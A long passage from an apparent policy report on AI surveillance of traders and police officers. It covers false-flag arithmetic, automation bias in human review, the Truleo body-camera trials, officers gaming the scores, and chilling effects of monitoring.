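Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that FINRA greatly expanded its guidance on generative AI in December 2025, including on governance, testing and monitoring, and discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time. But neither FINRA nor the FCA appears to have set a minimum accuracy for message surveillance. The British rules require arrangements that are effective and proportionate to the firm's business, so each bank must decide how many missed cases to accept.

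The FCA seems keener than FINRA to promote the technology. Its 2024 trial invited developers to find kinds of market abuse that traditional rules struggle to detect. In 2025, according to A-Team Insight, it said surveillance would have to evolve to catch "ever more complex forms of market abuse". It has also warned that firms' governance must keep pace with AI. That warning is sensible given the failures the FCA had just described, none of which involved advanced AI. A firm that fails to notice for three years that its news feed is off may also not notice that an update has made its language model worse.

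Regulators are also starting to use similar tools. MLex's *UK finance regulator told to prepare for increasingly capable AI* (2026) reports that a review the FCA published in July recommended building AI-enabled supervision. In December, Davis's *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (2026) reported that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communication. Regulators' software may increasingly catch what a bank's own surveillance misses.

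### Why traders rarely resist together

Traders have not organised against AI surveillance the way London's police officers and American doctors have against audits of their work. Nobody appears to have studied why, but a few reasons are fairly plausible.

Most traders have no union, at least in the United States and Britain, so nobody collects their complaints or pays for a lawyer. A union could not get a bank to stop keeping and reviewing messages when the law requires it, but it could negotiate over how the software scores traders and how they can challenge an alert.

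Traders also know when they take the job that the compliance department may read what they type on the bank's systems. The Metropolitan Police's officers, by contrast, objected partly because the force had put existing records to a new use without consulting them. Replacing a word list with a language model may seem to traders like a small change, but it could be bigger than they realise, because the model can read all their conversations, most of which contain none of the listed words.

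An individual trader can say less in writing, telephone instead or switch to a private app, all of which are easier than campaigning against surveillance. He may also have little public sympathy, particularly after the Libor scandal, and good reason to worry that complaining will make him look as if he has something to hide.

The organised opposition comes from employers. SIFMA, which represents American securities firms, has asked the SEC to narrow the range of messages that firms must keep and to protect firms that make a reasonable effort to comply. According to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules*, the group's letter called the current rules outdated and overly broad, and complained that regulators punish even firms that acted in good faith.

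ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC planned to propose two changes to its record-keeping rules in October. One would clarify or remove the test of whether a message relates to a broker's "business as such", which determines whether the firm has to keep it. The SEC does not appear to have published either proposal yet. A narrower test would reduce firms' legal risk and might keep more of traders' private conversations out of the archive, but it would not give traders any new way to dispute a monitor's findings about the messages firms still keep.

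## From flag to finding: error rates, human checks and appeals

Banks complain that most of their surveillance alerts are false. Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alerts if misconduct is rare. The harm they do depends on the people who review them and on whether the person flagged can get a mistake corrected.

### Why most flags can be false

Precision, the share of flags that are real cases, depends on the base rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. As shares of all records:

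true flags = sensitivity × base rate

false flags = (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

precision = true flags ÷ (true flags + false flags)

A hypothetical police department records 10,000 encounters, 50 of which involve misconduct. Its monitor has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 45 of the 50 and misses five. Its specificity is 95%, so it also flags 5% of the 9,950 innocent encounters, or about 498. The sergeant therefore receives about 543 flags, of which 45 are correct, a precision of about 8%.

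Suppose the department says this software classifies 95% of encounters correctly, and the officers' union says about 92% of its flags are false. Both are right. The department could add that the sergeant would find 45 cases of misconduct by watching the 543 flagged encounters, but would expect fewer than three if he watched 543 chosen at random. The union could reply that software that never flagged anybody would classify 99.5% of encounters correctly. The flags are therefore useful for deciding which encounters the sergeant should watch, but a single flag is weak evidence of misconduct by an officer.

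| Invented case | Real flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cases in 10,000, specificity 95% | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| 50 cases in 10,000, specificity 99% | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 500 cases in 10,000, specificity 95% | 450 | 475 | 49% |

Raising the specificity to 99% removes four-fifths of the false flags, but more than two-thirds of all remaining flags are false. The software in the last row is no better than in the first, and its precision is six times as high only because misconduct is ten times as common.

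*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) expresses the same calculation in odds. In the first case, the odds that an encounter involves misconduct start at 1 to 199. A flag multiplies them by 18 (the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate), raising them to about 1 to 11. Someone who hears only that a flag makes misconduct 18 times as likely may conclude that the officer is probably guilty, a mistake called the prosecutor's fallacy.

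The court monitors who reviewed New York's police stops had an easier task, because the undocumented stops they sought were fairly common. Their software's precision was more than four times that of the invented monitor, even though it only doubled the share of real cases and the invented monitor raises it more than sixteenfold. At the other extreme, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites a large cybersecurity operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

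A precision figure from one workforce is a poor guide to another, and a buyer needs to know the base rate behind it. Often there is no precision figure. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) notes that the main studies validating risk tools for defendants awaiting trial usually report how well the tool ranks people, but rarely its precision at the cut-off that courts use.

San Francisco's police used an older system, without AI, to identify officers at risk of misconduct. It flagged those who passed fixed thresholds, such as three uses of force in three months. *SFPD EIS* (2018), a review by the University of Chicago's Center for Data Science and Public Policy, counted a flag as correct if an internal investigation went against the officer over an incident in the following 12 months. By that measure, only 61 of 941 flags (6.5%) were correct. Some of the others may have been right about officers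 whom the department wrongly cleared or never investigated.

### How false flags build up on one person

An officer who has 1,000 encounters a year and does nothing wrong in any of them can expect about 10 false flags if the monitor's false positive rate is 1%. If the errors are independent, her chance of getting through the year without a flag is about one in 23,000. A supervisor who finds 10 flags in her file could easily mistake them for a pattern of bad behaviour.

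In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. If the software misreads an officer's accent or dry humour once, it will probably do so again. Some innocent officers will therefore get many more than 10 flags and others hardly any, which makes the flags look even more like evidence of character.

Counting flags per person also punishes people for doing more work. A colleague with 200 innocent encounters can expect two false flags. If the department investigates anyone with five flags, it will investigate the busier officer and leave her colleague alone, although neither did anything wrong.

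Dividing the flags by the number of encounters solves that problem but doesn't account for harder assignments. An officer who works outside nightclubs, where recordings are noisy and crowded, will probably still collect more false flags per encounter. IACP's *Early Identification Systems* (2020), guidance from an international association of police chiefs, suggests that departments consider assignments, locations and peer groups when they set thresholds. Comparing that officer only with others who work outside nightclubs is fairer, but it could hide bad behavior across a whole squad.

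Mother Jones' *How Science Could Help Prevent Police Shootings* (2016) reports that the Charlotte police's older threshold system flagged more than 1,100 officers in a force of about 2,000. Almost everyone the researchers interviewed said the system ignored factors such as neighbourhoods and shifts, and the chief said that innocent officers felt accused. In San Francisco, some officers took pride in their flags as a sign of hard work.

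Better models can partly separate risk from activity. *Understanding and Improving Early Intervention Systems* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024) used more than a decade of Chicago police records to predict misconduct. Differences in activity, such as arrests and guns recovered, explained less than half of the differences in officers' risk scores. The 2% of officers with the highest scores accounted for 10% of on-duty misconduct, but most misconduct involved officers the model would not have rated high risk.

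In the Chicago study, Stoddard and colleagues also found that the model's flags were not much better than random guesses when it used only complaints that investigators had upheld. Rejected and pending complaints therefore contain useful information, perhaps because investigators often cannot prove what happened. This complicates one criticism of the Metropolitan Police's system, which is that it counts complaints the force has rejected. Rejected and pending complaints may be good enough grounds for offering an officer support, but it would be unfair to discipline someone over unproven allegations.

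### What a human reviewer adds

Human review can remove many false flags if the reviewer is able to check them. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, had 66 law students decide whether debt-collection cases met seven legal requirements. A court had already decided each case in favour of a company that buys unpaid debts. One group of students also had an AI's recommendations, with the relevant passages quoted from the court files.

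The students with AI were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. On the requirement about the date of the last payment, the share of their rejections that were correct rose from 41% to 57%, with no sign that they missed more defects. They caught most of the AI's mistakes. They were slightly more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, though the differences could be due to chance. The students had up to 10 minutes per case, whereas the Los Angeles court's attorneys spend about four, so the benefits could differ in a busy office.

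San Francisco's human check did much worse. A sergeant reviewed 1,333 flags from the threshold system and forwarded 941. His review left the share of correct flags unchanged at 6.5%, and he dismissed 25 of the 86 correct ones. The Center for Data Science and Public Policy concluded that the review was essentially random. The center had developed a competing system, but the sergeant's figures support its conclusion.

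The difference in tasks probably matters more than the difference in reviewers. The law students could look up a date on a quoted page, while the sergeant had to judge whether an officer would get into trouble within a year, which no one could determine from the file. A flag that points to an insult four minutes into a recording is much easier to review than one that labels an officer "high risk".

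### When reviewers follow the machine

Reviewers may also agree with a flag because the software raised it. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, studied staff at the company Anoki who check AI-generated advertisements for faults, such as a suitcase with a misplaced wheel. One reviewer checked the same 60 ads twice, two weeks apart, and marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes when the AI's flags were on screen but in 19% when they were hidden.

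Some of the extra marks may be real faults that the reviewer would otherwise have overlooked. The flags also seemed to help the reviewer concentrate. Without them, the reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads and 12% in the last 20, while the typical time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. There was no such decline when the reviewer had flags.

The reviewers as a group accepted 75% of the AI's flags about products. On a separate set of scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the AI's output, only 46% of its flags were right. Agarwaal and colleagues point out that the ads under review probably contained more faults, which would raise the share of correct flags, and that they can't tell how much of the agreement was misplaced trust. An employer whose sergeants uphold three-quarters of all flags would likewise be unable to tell whether the monitor was good or the sergeants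 were deferring to it.

Medical experiments give clearer evidence because the researchers knew the right answers. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. After statistical adjustment, these doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

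All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have reduced over-reliance on the AI, but it did not eliminate it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires human overseers to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, but the trial suggests that this awareness may not be enough.

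Experience seems to help people resist wrong AI suggestions, but studies disagree on how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI flags cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%. The flags made no difference to very experienced readers, though each group made only 30 such readings. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier mammogram experiment in which experts were misled too. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. That experiment used a simulated system whose first 10 suggestions were all correct, to win the readers' trust.

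People sometimes correct a machine's mistakes more readily than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked an opinion from either an AI or another person. When that opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader would decide correctly were about twice as high if it had come from the AI. But the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen. The second readers' corrections only partly made up for this, and final accuracy was 80.8% with the AI, compared with 85.0% with a human first reader.

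### Too many flags

The sergeant would need about 90 hours to review the invented department's 543 flags at 10 minutes each, and may become less careful long before the end. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 clinicians in and around New York City responded to computer reminders, such as those for vaccines and screening. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth.

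Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received per visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But the number of patients they saw made no clear difference, and their response to new reminders did not decline over time. This suggests that fatigue came less from long exposure than from too many uninformative reminders at once. The study was observational, so other differences between the clinicians may have contributed. If the result carries over to audits, a department could help its reviewers by combining repeated flags about the same incident.

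*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on hospital monitors, found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts. Nurses sometimes ignored or disabled alarms, including ones that could have signalled that a patient was getting worse.

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a transcript is a different task, but a sergeant who has just dismissed 11 false flags in a row may be too quick to dismiss the twelfth. If he wrongly dismissed a fifth of the department's 45 real cases, it would lose nine, nearly twice as many as the software missed.

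Researchers have found this effect hard to reduce. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines one possible remedy, inserting extra test cases into the task. A department could similarly add a few recordings with known misconduct to the sergeant's queue. Even if this did not keep him alert, it would show how many of them he missed.

### The cases nobody flagged

A reviewer who sees only flagged cases never learns about the missed ones, which can be far more common than false flags. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) compares an AI's labels on LinkedIn records with labels from people who read the records blind. A pilot check of 350 records found eight false positives and 62 misses.

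Human readers can catch some of what a monitor misses. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* studied what would happen if radiologists stopped reading the mammograms that an AI judged to be clear. In ordinary practice, radiologists had caught 141 of the 223 cancers in those mammograms, but they had to read about 85,000 mammograms to do so, or roughly 600 for each cancer caught. The AI also did not clear 66 other cancers that the radiologists had missed.

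Sampling takes much less work, but small samples reveal little about rare misconduct. In the invented department, there are five real cases among about 9,457 unflagged encounters. If the sergeant watches 500 of these at random, he will most likely find no misconduct. That result would be compatible with as many as 56 missed cases at 95% confidence, so the monitor's true sensitivity could be as low as about 45%, half of what the department believes.

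The department can learn more from the same effort by sampling heavily just below the cut-off, where missed cases are more likely, as long as it also draws some records at random from the rest. It can also check unflagged encounters that led to complaints or injuries. These methods won't produce an exact figure, but they could reveal a serious weakness that reviewing only flagged encounters would miss.

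Reviewers need to check the whole record even when the monitor has flagged only part of it. In the advertising study, 26 of the 29 product problems that the AI had not flagged came from a single reviewer, although at least one colleague had reviewed the same scene.

### What a fair check needs

A fair review starts with the original record, because a transcript or score may contain the mistake in dispute. The person under review needs the same access as the reviewer. The police chiefs' guidance lets each department decide whether officers may see the information it holds on them. An officer who can't see it is unlikely to notice if the software attributed a driver's words to her.

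The monitor should also give a reason that people can check, such as the time of the remark and the rule it may have broken. Worledge and colleagues review earlier research which found that free-form explanations can make people rely more on wrong advice, while pointing them to evidence they can verify can reduce that reliance. Checking is much harder when a vendor treats its scoring method as a trade secret, as the maker of TrustStat does.

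Before a flag leads to discipline, a second person should examine the record without seeing the flag, the score or the first reviewer's opinion. If that person reviews only flagged records, he will know that the software flagged them, so the department should mix in unflagged ones. This doubles some of the work, which is probably not worth it for a coaching email but is modest for a decision that could end a career. If the two reviewers disagree, the standard may be unclear, and the officer should get the benefit of the doubt.

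An organisation also needs to measure errors separately for different groups, because a good average can hide a high error rate for some of them. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested speech recognition from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on speakers from the Pacific Northwest. On average, the systems got 15% of words wrong for white speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for members of the Yakama Nation and 23% for Mexican Americans.

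The choice of product mattered at least as much. Amazon's error rate for Mexican American speakers, its worst group, was 13%, slightly lower than Apple's 14% for white speakers. Newer software may have narrowed the gaps. But because transcript errors don't all affect the score, a department that buys a monitor should still find out whether it wrongly flags officers with some accents more often than others. Human review won't necessarily correct a biased monitor. EU Policy Lab (2025) describes a European Commission experiment in which recruitment and banking professionals were just as likely to follow advice from an AI that had not been designed to be fair as from one that had.

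Some false flags will survive these checks, so the people affected need a way to appeal. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal and have the power to change the result. An officer who received one of the Metropolitan Police's prevention notices over a cancelled day of leave might need only a short conversation and a corrected roster. The penalty should normally wait until the appeal is over, but under Cigna's downcoding, doctors lost the money before any appeal was decided.

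When an officer wins an appeal, the department must also correct its data. If the transcript attributed a driver's swearing to the officer, the department should correct the line, recalculate the score and remove the flag from her total. Otherwise, an officer who wins eight of 10 appeals will still have 10 flags on file instead of two, enough to trigger an investigation if the threshold is five. The department also has to correct any copies in other databases and in the examples it uses to train the next version of the monitor.

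Successful appeals show where the monitor goes wrong, but a monitor that draws few appeals may still be inaccurate. People may let a minor flag stand because appealing takes time or might annoy a supervisor. If the monitor fails to flag an officer who insulted a member of the public, nobody but that person is likely to object. A department should therefore investigate the person's complaint even if the software gave the encounter a high score.

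## What trials show about behaviour under AI audit

Departments buy AI audit partly to find misconduct and partly in the hope that officers will behave better if they know they are being audited. To test the second aim, four American police agencies randomly chose which officers would get feedback from Truleo, the software that scores transcripts of body-camera audio. Because all four already had body cameras, this section starts with what cameras achieve without AI.

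### Body cameras without AI

The largest trial of body-worn cameras took place in Washington, DC. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock report in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* that the city's police randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 officers and left another 1,035 without them. Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others, so most officers kept to their assigned group. The researchers used police records to compare the two groups over seven months.

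The cameras made no clear difference to any measured outcome. The best estimate was that they increased uses of force by 74 per 1,000 officers per year, but the margin of error ran from about 100 fewer to about 240 more. Complaints also rose slightly, but that could easily be due to chance. There were no significant effects on arrests, traffic tickets or court outcomes either.

Yokum and colleagues looked for reasons why the trial might have missed a real effect. Officers without cameras often worked alongside colleagues who had them, which could have improved the behaviour of both groups, but neither use of force nor complaints against officers changed in either group after the cameras arrived. Bystanders' phones and street cameras might already have improved officers' behaviour, but the body cameras made no difference at night either, when there is less other filming. Officers also seem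 to have switched their cameras on when they should.

Trials elsewhere have given mixed results. Mustafa and Husain cite one trial where officers were about half as likely to use force on shifts with cameras, and note that the London trial found 33% fewer allegations per officer in teams that wore them. They also cite a systematic review that found no clear or consistent effect on most kinds of behaviour.

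One explanation for the disappointing results is that officers rarely expect anyone to watch the footage. *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, which reports the Arizona trial, calls officers' belief that someone will review it a "central precondition" for better conduct, an idea from deterrence theory, in which the likelihood of getting caught matters a lot. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, supervisors in Phoenix check one random video per officer per week. Under that rule, an officer who recorded as much as the Washington average would have about 8% of her videos checked, and many departments check less.

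That explanation is plausible but incomplete. An officer who punches somebody can expect a complaint, and an investigator will probably then watch the video, even if supervisors check few videos at random. Routine review should have more effect on conduct that people seldom report, such as sarcasm or failing to explain a stop. If so, AI audit is more likely to change how officers talk than how often they use force.

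### Aurora and Richland County

The criminologist Ian Adams and his colleagues ran two trials, one with the police department in Aurora, Colorado, and one with the sheriff's department in Richland County, South Carolina. They preregistered both, publishing their plans in advance so that they could not later switch unnoticed to measures that gave better results. In *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence*, Adams, McLean and Alpert (2026) call the findings "mixed but positive".

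Unlike Richland County, Aurora was operating under a consent decree, a legally binding agreement to reform under outside supervision. The decree followed the 2019 death in custody of Elijah McClain, a 23-year-old Black man. Axios' *Aurora police struggle to overhaul problems* (2022) reports that the decree gave the city's police and fire departments 70 mandates, and that by May 2022 they were complying with only a quarter of them.

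Adams explained the trial's design in Asher's *Policing in the Age of AI with Ian Adams*, a podcast interview from early 2026. The researchers randomly assigned officers to three groups. The first carried on as usual. Officers in the second had a dashboard that graded their language from the previous day. In the third, supervisors received the grades and passed them on to the officers. Long explanations earned high grades, while insults, threats and profanity earned low ones. Most ordinary police talk fell in between.

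The two departments improved in different ways. In Aurora, the low-graded language became less common. In Richland County, deputies had more encounters that the software rated highly professional.

Most of what is publicly known about the size of these effects comes from an executive summary that circulated in 2024, before the article was published. The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* cites the summary's finding that profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 Aurora officers between July and December 2023. NHPR quotes the summary's claim that Truleo "nearly doubled" highly professional behaviour in Richland County. Adams recalled in 2026 that Richland deputies used up to about 80% more explanatory language. The abstract of the published article supports the direction of both results but gives no percentages.

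It is also unclear whether the 57% compares the officers with a control group or with their own earlier behaviour. The consent decree was pushing the whole department to change at the time, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the software's effect. Without the number of incidents, it is hard to tell how much the public would notice. A 57% fall from 100 incidents per 1,000 encounters would mean 57 fewer incidents, but a fall from five would mean about three fewer.

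The article calls the two departments' results "mixed", which seems fairer than what Adams told Asher, that they gave a "consistent picture" of AI feedback improving professionalism. If the software worked the same way everywhere, both departments should have had less bad language and more good explanations, but each is reported to have made only one of these gains.

Adams and colleagues suggest that the institutional setting shaped the results. Officers under a consent decree may well worry more about being caught saying something offensive than about earning praise. But a comparison of two agencies can't establish this, since the agencies also differ in location, leadership and type of work. Aurora's officers may simply have used more bad language to begin with and so had more room to improve.

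The researchers randomly assigned how officers received the feedback, which gives a better clue to how the feedback works. According to Adams, sending results straight to officers did more to increase long explanations, while sending them through a supervisor did more to reduce insults and threats. This makes sense if officers treat their own dashboard as coaching and a supervisor's involvement as a warning. It also fits the experiment by Schlund and Zitek, in which people disliked algorithmic monitoring less when its purpose was to help them develop.

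In both trials, the software must have scored the control group too, or the researchers would have had nothing to compare. The trials therefore measured the effect of giving officers or supervisors the scores, not the effect of scoring itself. If officers in the control group also watched their language because they knew about the software, introducing it would have a larger effect than the trials suggest.

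### The end of Aurora's contract

Aurora stopped using Truleo before it knew the results. The Denver Post reports that the city let its one-year, $250,000 contract end in March 2024, months before the researchers' summary appeared.

The trial's findings did not influence the decision to buy the software either. Art Acevedo, who had worked for Truleo, championed it as Aurora's interim police chief. CBS News' *Aurora Police Department getting new AI system to review bodycam footage* reports that, according to Acevedo, the city saw no conflict of interest because the discussions had begun before he arrived.

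Researchers could have used the cancellation to test whether officers had learned better habits or were only responding to the grades. If it was only the grades, their language should have gone back to normal within a few months of losing the dashboards. Aurora still had the recordings, which researchers could have scored later without telling anybody. Nobody appears to have published such a follow-up, and the trial did not establish whether the improvement outlasted the software.

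### The Arizona trial

A separate team at Arizona State University tested Truleo in the police departments of Apache Junction and Casa Grande. Together the departments had just under 100 officers, according to Arnold Ventures, which funded the study. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group of officers access to the software for six months and compared them with colleagues without it.

In both departments, officers with Truleo had more encounters that the software rated highly professional, but the differences were not statistically significant. With about 50 officers in each group, a trial could easily miss a moderate improvement. The true effect might be smaller than the one in Richland County or about the same.

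*AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports that officers with Truleo used significantly less force in Apache Junction and in some analyses that combined the two departments. If this result holds up, it matters more than any change in professionalism ratings, because force directly affects the public and the software doesn't measure it.

The combined result became weaker, however, when the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. They had tested for changes in professionalism, force, complaints, stops, arrests and citations in each of two departments, making 12 tests. Even if the software had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 46% chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level. The corrections therefore require stronger evidence from each test.

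Force is also fairly rare, so in a small department a few incidents can produce a large percentage change. Moving one officer from night shifts to a desk might be enough. The Washington trial had more than 20 times as many officers and found no detectable effect on force, although it tested cameras without AI review. The Apache Junction result justifies a larger trial, but a department should not count on it yet.

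The researchers suggest also analysing the results with Bayesian probabilities, which estimate how likely it is that the software helped, not just whether a result passes a fixed threshold. A police chief may reasonably find that more useful. But software that very probably helps may still help too little to justify its price, so the chief would also need to know the likely size of the benefit.

A third, much larger agency, the Arizona Department of Public Safety (the state police), was supposed to take part, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Process and Outcome Evaluation of Automated Body-Worn Camera Review Technology*. Arizona State University lists a grant of $501,238 for all three agencies, covering 2024 and 2025. In October 2024, the department announced in Truleo's *Recognizing Police Professionalism* that it was joining. The published article covers only the two small departments,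 and no results from the state police appear to be public. Those results could do a lot to settle whether the findings on professionalism and force were real.

Michael White, who leads the research, said five months into the project that both small departments had taken up the technology "almost seamlessly". Smooth adoption is poor evidence that the technology helps. Adams's team ran a trial of Draft One, Axon's software for drafting police reports. About half of the officers who used it said it definitely helped them write faster, Adams told Asher, but their records showed no time saved.

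### Playing to the score

The main outcome in all these trials was the monitor's own score. This is a serious weakness because officers can raise their scores by learning what the software rewards, and the researchers found that some had done so.

Adams told NHPR that Truleo credited officers with professionalism when they used more than 25 words to explain something, and that some officers told his team they were deliberately following the software's rules. White said officers in Arizona were "acutely aware" of what to say to get the automatic email praising a highly professional encounter. Truleo's co-founder, Anthony Tassone, compares officers reviewing their results to athletes watching last night's game.

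Adams's response to the officers who tailored their behaviour to the scoring rules was "So what?" A driver who gets a proper explanation may not care whether the officer gave it out of respect or to earn points. Most training works similarly. A new waiter may smile only because the manager insists, but the customers still get better service.

Some evidence suggests that explanations help. In the Oakland research led by Jennifer Eberhardt, stops were more likely to escalate when officers opened with orders than when they opened with reasons. White also cites research suggesting that encounters are less likely to escalate when officers communicate and listen more.

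But those findings may not carry over to officers who explain themselves because software rewards it. An officer who explains things unprompted may also be patient, notice that a driver is frightened and give her time to find her licence. Software that rewards only the explanation could produce more explanations without more patience. The driver's behaviour may also account for part of the pattern, since an officer has less chance to give reasons to someone who is already shouting.

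A change in an officer's behaviour should be judged by whether it leaves the person stopped better off. Suppose an officer used to tell drivers, "You were doing 52 in a 35 zone." After seeing his scores, he says, "I stopped you because you were doing 52 in a 35 zone. There's a school on the next block and children cross here at three, so please slow down." He may have added the second sentence purely for the score, but the driver has learned something useful, which is what the department wanted.

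If the officer recited the same 30 words about road safety to everybody he stopped, including a driver who speaks no English and another who has already apologised and asked to get to hospital, the software would give him the same credit. This would be gaming, because his score would rise without policing getting any better.

A fixed cut-off can also exaggerate a real change. An officer whose explanations usually run to 22 words would get no credit, but could get it almost every time by adding a few more words. If many Richland deputies were just below the cut-off, their highly professional encounters could have nearly doubled even if their explanations became only slightly longer. Adams's figure of 80% more explanatory language would suggest a bigger change if it is a count of words, but it may be a count of encounters that passed the cut-off.

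Aurora's result is harder to dismiss because an officer who stops insulting people has improved by almost any standard, whereas a rule about explanations uses length as a stand-in for quality. But an officer could still mute his microphone before swearing. The City of Aurora's *Body-Worn Camera Compliance Audit Part 1* (2022) had already found that officers needed to follow the rules on muting and activating cameras more closely, so a trial should check whether seeing their scores leads officers to record less.

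Jorgensen and colleagues list two further risks of scoring officers this way. Some officers may become rigid when a situation calls for flexibility. The worst officers may learn to avoid flags, and their good scores would then give supervisors false confidence. Both could happen in a department that improves on average, so the trials can't rule out that most officers became a little more polite while a few learned to avoid flags.

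The San Diego sepsis trial had the same problem, since physicians may have improved their notes more than their treatment. Better notes help the next doctor who reads them, and a longer explanation may help a driver, but neither was the audit's ultimate purpose.

### Measuring behaviour without the monitor

Researchers could separate gaming from improvement by measuring something the monitor doesn't score. For example, people could rate a random sample of encounters without knowing which officers had received feedback. The Virginia Beach study of de-escalation training, *Artificial intelligence in police research*, shows why this check is useful, since human coders and the software disagreed about what had improved.

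The people officers stop could also answer a short survey, ideally including whether they understood the reason for the stop. That would show directly whether the 30 words had helped. Response rates would probably be low, and someone with a speeding ticket may be reluctant to praise the officer, but these problems should affect the feedback and control groups about equally.

Police records are cheaper to use. The Arizona team planned to look at injuries, complaints and hit rates, the share of searches that turn up something illegal. An officer can't raise his hit rate by talking for longer, but he can by searching only when he is almost certain to find something, so the researchers would need to count his searches too.

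It would be better to publish the rules and keep a separate human check that doesn't affect anyone's score. If the 25-word rule were secret, officers couldn't aim for it, but they would probably work it out after a few weeks with a dashboard. An officer also needs to know why she received a low score in order to learn from it or contest it.

### Monitoring in other workplaces

Few trials have tested AI audit, but many studies have examined older kinds of electronic monitoring, such as software that counts keystrokes or records calls. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples of workers. Monitoring had essentially no relationship with performance (average correlation −0.01). It was associated with slightly more stress (0.11) and slightly more counterproductive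 behaviour (0.09), which monitoring is often meant to prevent.

Ravid, White, Tomczak and colleagues (2022) reached similar conclusions from 94 samples in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but they did find more stress among monitored workers, whatever form the monitoring took. Workers had better attitudes when their employers were open about the monitoring and made it less invasive.

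The harms in these studies are small on average. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between workers. But averages across so many kinds of job can hide larger effects in some of them, both good and bad. The results in Aurora and Richland County give some reason to think that a monitor that gives a police officer specific feedback the next morning may work much better than one that silently counts a clerk's keystrokes.

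The police trials may also be consistent with this research because a professionalism score covers only a narrow part of an officer's job, and she has been told which part. She could improve her score while her overall performance stayed the same, or while she put less effort into work that the software ignores. She could also make fewer stops, since a stop she doesn't make can't lower her score. Cameras alone did not have that effect in Washington, where officers with and without them made similar numbers of arrests and wrote similar numbers of tickets. The Arizona researchers rightly counted stops, arrests and citations as well, but with fewer than 100 officers, only a large drop would have been easy to detect.

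## Avoidance and chilling effects among monitored professionals

Professionals can respond to monitoring by moving their conduct out of the monitor's sight, which is avoidance. For example, a trader might discuss a deal on a private app. They can also give up legitimate speech or action because they fear that the monitor will flag it, which is a chilling effect. A doctor might leave a tentative suspicion out of her notes in case an auditor later treats it as a missed diagnosis. A police officer who makes fewer stops or leaves her camera off gives the monitor less to flag, whether or not she treats people any better.

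### What a fall in flags can mean

In the earlier hypothetical, a police department's monitor produced 543 flags from 10,000 encounters, 45 of them correct. A year later it produces 434, a fifth fewer, and the chief would like to attribute the drop to better behaviour.

Less misconduct cannot be the whole explanation, because the monitor flags 5% of innocent encounters and would still wrongly flag about 500 if all misconduct had stopped. Officers may have left their cameras off in a fifth of encounters. They may have stopped joking with drivers because the software mistakes jokes for mockery, which would remove false flags without reducing misconduct. Or they may have become more courteous, even in encounters that were never bad enough to count as misconduct, which would be a real improvement.

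To tell these apart, the chief needs evidence from outside the monitor:

| Response | Evidence for it | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | People who don't know the dates rate later encounters more highly | The public behaves better on camera, which makes the officer's job easier |
| Avoidance | Dispatch logs show calls with no recording, or work messages turn up on private phones | An officer forgets to press record, or the camera falls off |
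| Chilling effect | Officers stop making justified stops, or doctors omit suspicions that colleagues need | There is less crime, or patients have simpler problems |

The Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, says that the most consistent finding about police body cameras is a fall in complaints, but that it is unclear how much of the fall comes from changes in officers' behaviour and how much from changes in the public's.

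### Traders' private messages

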